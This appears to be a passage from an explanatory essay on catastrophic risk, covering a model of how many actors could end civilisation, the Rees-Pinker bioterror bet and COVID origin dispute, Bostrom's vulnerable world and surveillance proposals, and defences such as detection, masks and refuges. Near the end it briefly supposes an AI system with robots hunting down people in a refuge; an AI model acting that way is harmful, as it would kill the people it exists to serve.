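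In these terms, the claimed limit is that *n* has always been zero for human extinction. Zero times any *p* is zero, so the limit would protect people no matter how many of them wanted everyone dead. Once *n* is above zero, safety depends on motives, mistakes and defences. The nine leaders are consistent with this limit, because probably none of their arsenals would kill everyone, and Sotos's model is about the end of technical civilisation, which some people could survive.

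Several of the model's assumptions make the risk look too high, including that every attempt works and that one success is enough. Aum tried repeatedly and failed. If only one attempt in ten worked technically, and the police stopped half of those, the risk would fall from 3 per cent to 0.15 per cent. For the 30,000 people to pose the same risk as the nine leaders, 97 of every 100 attempts would have to fail.

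It also treats *n* and *p* as fixed. But *n* rises as tools get easier to use, and a first attack might inspire imitators or frighten governments into much stricter controls. *p* also has to include accidents, which depend on how often and how carefully people handle something dangerous, so a person with no wish to hurt anyone can still have a high *p*.

Independence is the least realistic assumption, because the same war, ideology or news story can motivate many people at once. Suppose that nobody would act in 99 years out of 100, but that in one terrible year each of the 30,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting. Each person's average yearly chance is still 1 in a million, but the yearly risk to civilisation falls from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent, because attackers tend to act in the same year and civilisation can end only once. Shared motives therefore reduce the risk if a single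 attack is enough, but increase it if several are needed, since about three people would act in the terrible year and might overwhelm defences that could have handled one.

How many people would act is mostly guesswork. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to destroy civilisation. He thinks halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would need one willing person or a thousand to devastate the world, so halving the number would help only if that left too few people to use it. In Sotos's model, halving *p* nearly halves a small risk, but it would reduce the 95 per cent risk in the table's last row only to 78 per cent.

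### Joy, Rees and a $400 bet

People worried about the number of actors long before anyone wrote down the model. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction." He expected the new weapons to come from genetics, robotics or molecular machines, and wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research. Amodei later took up his warning.

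Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made the case in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. He gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving until 2100, which implies an average risk of at least about 0.7 per cent a year. He was concerned about "error" as well as "terror", so his argument did not depend on many biologists being murderous.

Rees also offered a bet on the website Long Bets that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological disaster, and he worried about "individual weirdos" like those who wrote computer viruses. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with $400 for charity at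 stake.

The two men gave their reasons in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021). Pinker argued that predictions of doom are easy to make and had all proved false, and that people listen to them too readily because pessimists seem responsible and optimists naive. He added that few people want senseless destruction, that only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a disease, and that complicated plots tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, betrayal or surveillance. Rees replied that years of steady progress can end in one sudden loss, and that even one successful plot is too many if the damage spreads worldwide.

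COVID-19 then killed far more than a million people. Rees and Pinker had excluded natural pandemics from their bet, so the outcome depended on whether the virus had passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two men agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 they agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. They took this rule from Tamay's question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin*, where forecasters collectively put the chance at 3 per cent. In December 2024 the science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the laboratory theory, went through the list and expected none of the agencies to take a position.

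Pinker (2024), in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, wrote that he had won, but that this did not settle the scientific question. Yet by then both men thought a laboratory leak was more likely than not, and Pinker told Ridley he put the chance at 60 per cent.

The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. An expert group set up by the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that most of the scientific evidence supported an animal origin, but it never got the data it needed to assess a laboratory accident, according to ASCP's *WHO Expert Group Unable To Determine Consensus Answer On COVID-19’s Origin* (2025). Twenty-three of the group's 27 original members defended that conclusion in Nature's *COVID’s origins*. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) asserts that the virus came from a laboratory. Carlson's *Animal spillover?* (2026) reports that the argument revived in July 2026 because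 of the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former US infectious disease chief.

If the virus did escape from a laboratory, Rees was right that a few people could kill millions without meaning to, and Pinker's argument that skilled murderers are scarce does not apply to such accidents. But the threshold in the bet was one casualty for every 8,000 people in the world, so even if Rees had won outright, he would have shown very little about extinction.

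### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom turned these worries into a general hypothesis. Inventors keep drawing balls from an urn and cannot put any back, and the hypothesis is that at least one ball is black. More exactly, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

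- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

He illustrates the danger with an imagined history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. In 1933 Leo Szilard, who really did think of the nuclear chain reaction that year, discovers that a little glass, metal and electricity would be enough. Szilard can't persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Perhaps the American government closes every physics department, but the dismissed students then wonder why, and some of them work it out.

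Confiscating the ingredients would be no easier, since broken glass is everywhere. Extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments keep some order with informers, constant raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, civil wars continue until they have ruined society so badly that the survivors can no longer build bombs.

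A weapon that spreads by itself would not need hundreds of attackers. Bostrom imagines one that five people with some skill could make in a year, and a single release could kill billions. He thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years after someone discovered how to make it, because groups like Aum and al-Qaeda would try to use it.

Not every black ball would work through fanatics:

| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong |
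|---|---|
| Easy nukes | So many people gain a terrible weapon that some of them use it |
| Safe first strike | Governments that want to survive have a strong reason to attack first |
| Worse global warming | Millions of people each do slight harm, and it adds up to a disaster |
| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment that seemed safe destroys the planet |

Stopping fanatics would do nothing about the last three. No actor can devastate the world alone through warming, much as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of an economy that gradually starves people.

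Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen finds it useful to contrast it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", the idea that technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are. He implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts.

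How hard a weapon is to make can be a matter of luck. Nielsen estimates that a kiloton of explosive energy would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so the energy in the first nuclear bombs was not what made them expensive.

He also describes an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain covered in a thin protective layer. Its inhabitants have never seen fire, since carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But burning magnesium is hot enough to take the oxygen from carbon dioxide, so one strong spark with a little oxygen could set the whole desert alight. The inhabitants would think this absurd until they understood the chemistry, and after that any of them could start the fire. The example proves only that a vulnerable world is possible, and whether people live in one depends on facts that nobody has discovered yet.

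### Watching everyone

Bostrom considers several ways to protect a vulnerable world. He thinks stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and catastrophic in itself, though scientists could avoid particular lines of research and work on protective technology first. Changing people's motives would have to work on nearly everyone. The only general solutions he finds are preventive policing good enough to catch every attempt and global governance strong enough to bind every state.

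He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far policing might have to go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Global governance would also be necessary, because somebody could prepare the attack in any country that refused to monitor its citizens.

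He also argues that governments might have to build all this before they knew they needed it. A blogger could explain a dangerous discovery to the world within a week of its publication, but a surveillance system would take years to set up. One compromise is to build the system and leave it mostly switched off, though he admits even this would make oppression more likely.

The obvious objection to stronger government is the risk of tyranny, and Bostrom concedes much of it. Despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and if a bad ideology took over a world government, the change might be irreversible. He says he has not tried to weigh these dangers against the ones he wants to prevent. He argues that the possibility of a black ball is one more reason for stronger government, but leaves open whether that reason is sufficient.

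Even a very accurate system would accuse many innocent people. If one person in a million wanted to destroy civilisation, there would be 8,000 such people. A system that wrongly accused one person in 10,000 would accuse 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept that ratio after a few cities had been destroyed, but it would be much harder to justify before any attack.

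The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single world government would be safer. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide* (2018), he compares such a government to a person whose mood changes every month and who dies the first time it turns suicidal. To live to 83, the person needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A divided world can survive one government's terrible idea because other governments don't share it. Hanson also worries that large organisations decay with age, and that a world government would have no rivals to replace it.

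In Sotos's terms, Bostrom's remedy would reduce the number of dangerous actors to one, but one more powerful than any in history. A government that could watch everyone and had no foreign enemies might also be the first human actor able to find and kill everyone. It would have little to fear from retaliation, and if machines did its policing, it would need few people to carry out its orders. It might have no reason to kill everyone, but its subjects' survival would depend entirely on its motives. According to the argument, people have so far avoided that dependence because no one had the means to destroy humanity.

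Nielsen looks for something less drastic that would keep most of the benefits of a free society. He sketches "provably beneficial surveillance" and suggests taxing companies for the dangers they create, as some governments tax carbon. Checking orders for synthetic DNA is an existing example of narrow monitoring, since it covers only the purchase and not the rest of the customer's life. Narrow monitoring works only if the weapon has an ingredient that is hard to do without, so it would have been useless against bombs made of glass and metal.

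### Making attacks survivable

Governments could make attacks less deadly instead of trying to stop every one. In the formula for survivors, *N*(1 − *rf*), this means reducing *r*, the share of people an attack reaches, or *f*, the share of those reached who die. Such defences also work against accidents and natural diseases, and nobody has to identify the attacker in advance or wear a camera.

Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow by doubling. If cases double every three days, noticing the disease ten days sooner means facing about a tenth as many cases. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage even if no one has seen a doctor. But a warning saves lives only if people can act on it. COVID-19 vaccines arrived within a year, which Rees and Pinker call one of the greatest achievements of science, but AIDS still had no vaccine after forty years.

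Protective equipment can help before anyone understands a disease. An N95 mask must stop at least 95 per cent of particles in official tests, though it protects less if air leaks in around the edges. Better filters and ultraviolet lamps can clean the air in a building continuously, so people don't have to remember to do anything.

None of these measures has to be perfect. If each sick person would infect three others, an epidemic shrinks once masks, clean air and other precautions prevent more than two-thirds of infections. If each would infect fifteen, the precautions must prevent more than 93 per cent. Policing a vulnerable world would have to meet a much higher standard, because one missed attempt could be fatal.

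Refuges are for when everything else fails. There is good historical evidence that isolation can work. In the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa kept ships away and had no deaths from the disease, while nearby Western Samoa let a ship land and lost about a fifth of its people.

Hanson, who dislikes the idea of a world government, argued for refuges in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008). He suggested selling tickets to them in advance, partly because the price would show how likely buyers thought a disaster was. A refuge for 10,000 people would reduce *r* by only about one part in a million and make no visible difference to the death toll, but Vermeer thinks the species could recover from a few thousand survivors.

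Nick Beckstead was more sceptical in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015). Many people already live on remote islands or in isolated communities, and others are in submarines or government bunkers at any given time. A purpose-built refuge would help only in a disaster that killed all of these people but spared those inside the refuge. Few disasters would do that, although mirror bacteria might, if the refuge could filter its air and grow its own food for years.

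Defence has other weaknesses. Bostrom notes that there may never be an affordable way to stop nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, and that for some technologies attack may always be easier than defence. A refuge would also be much less useful against an actor that went looking for it, such as an AI system with working robots, than against a disease, which can't search for people. Nielsen adds that markets supply too little protection because much of the benefit goes to people who haven't paid. For example, a company that cleans the air in its offices also protects everyone its staff would have infected.

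Some defences could make an attack more tempting. The Soviet Union could not safely use a contagious weapon against China, partly because its own people might have caught the disease. A government that had secretly protected its population, or a cult with a well-stocked bunker, would have less to fear from the disease. Clean air and good masks in every country would not give an attacker this advantage, because the intended victims would have them too.
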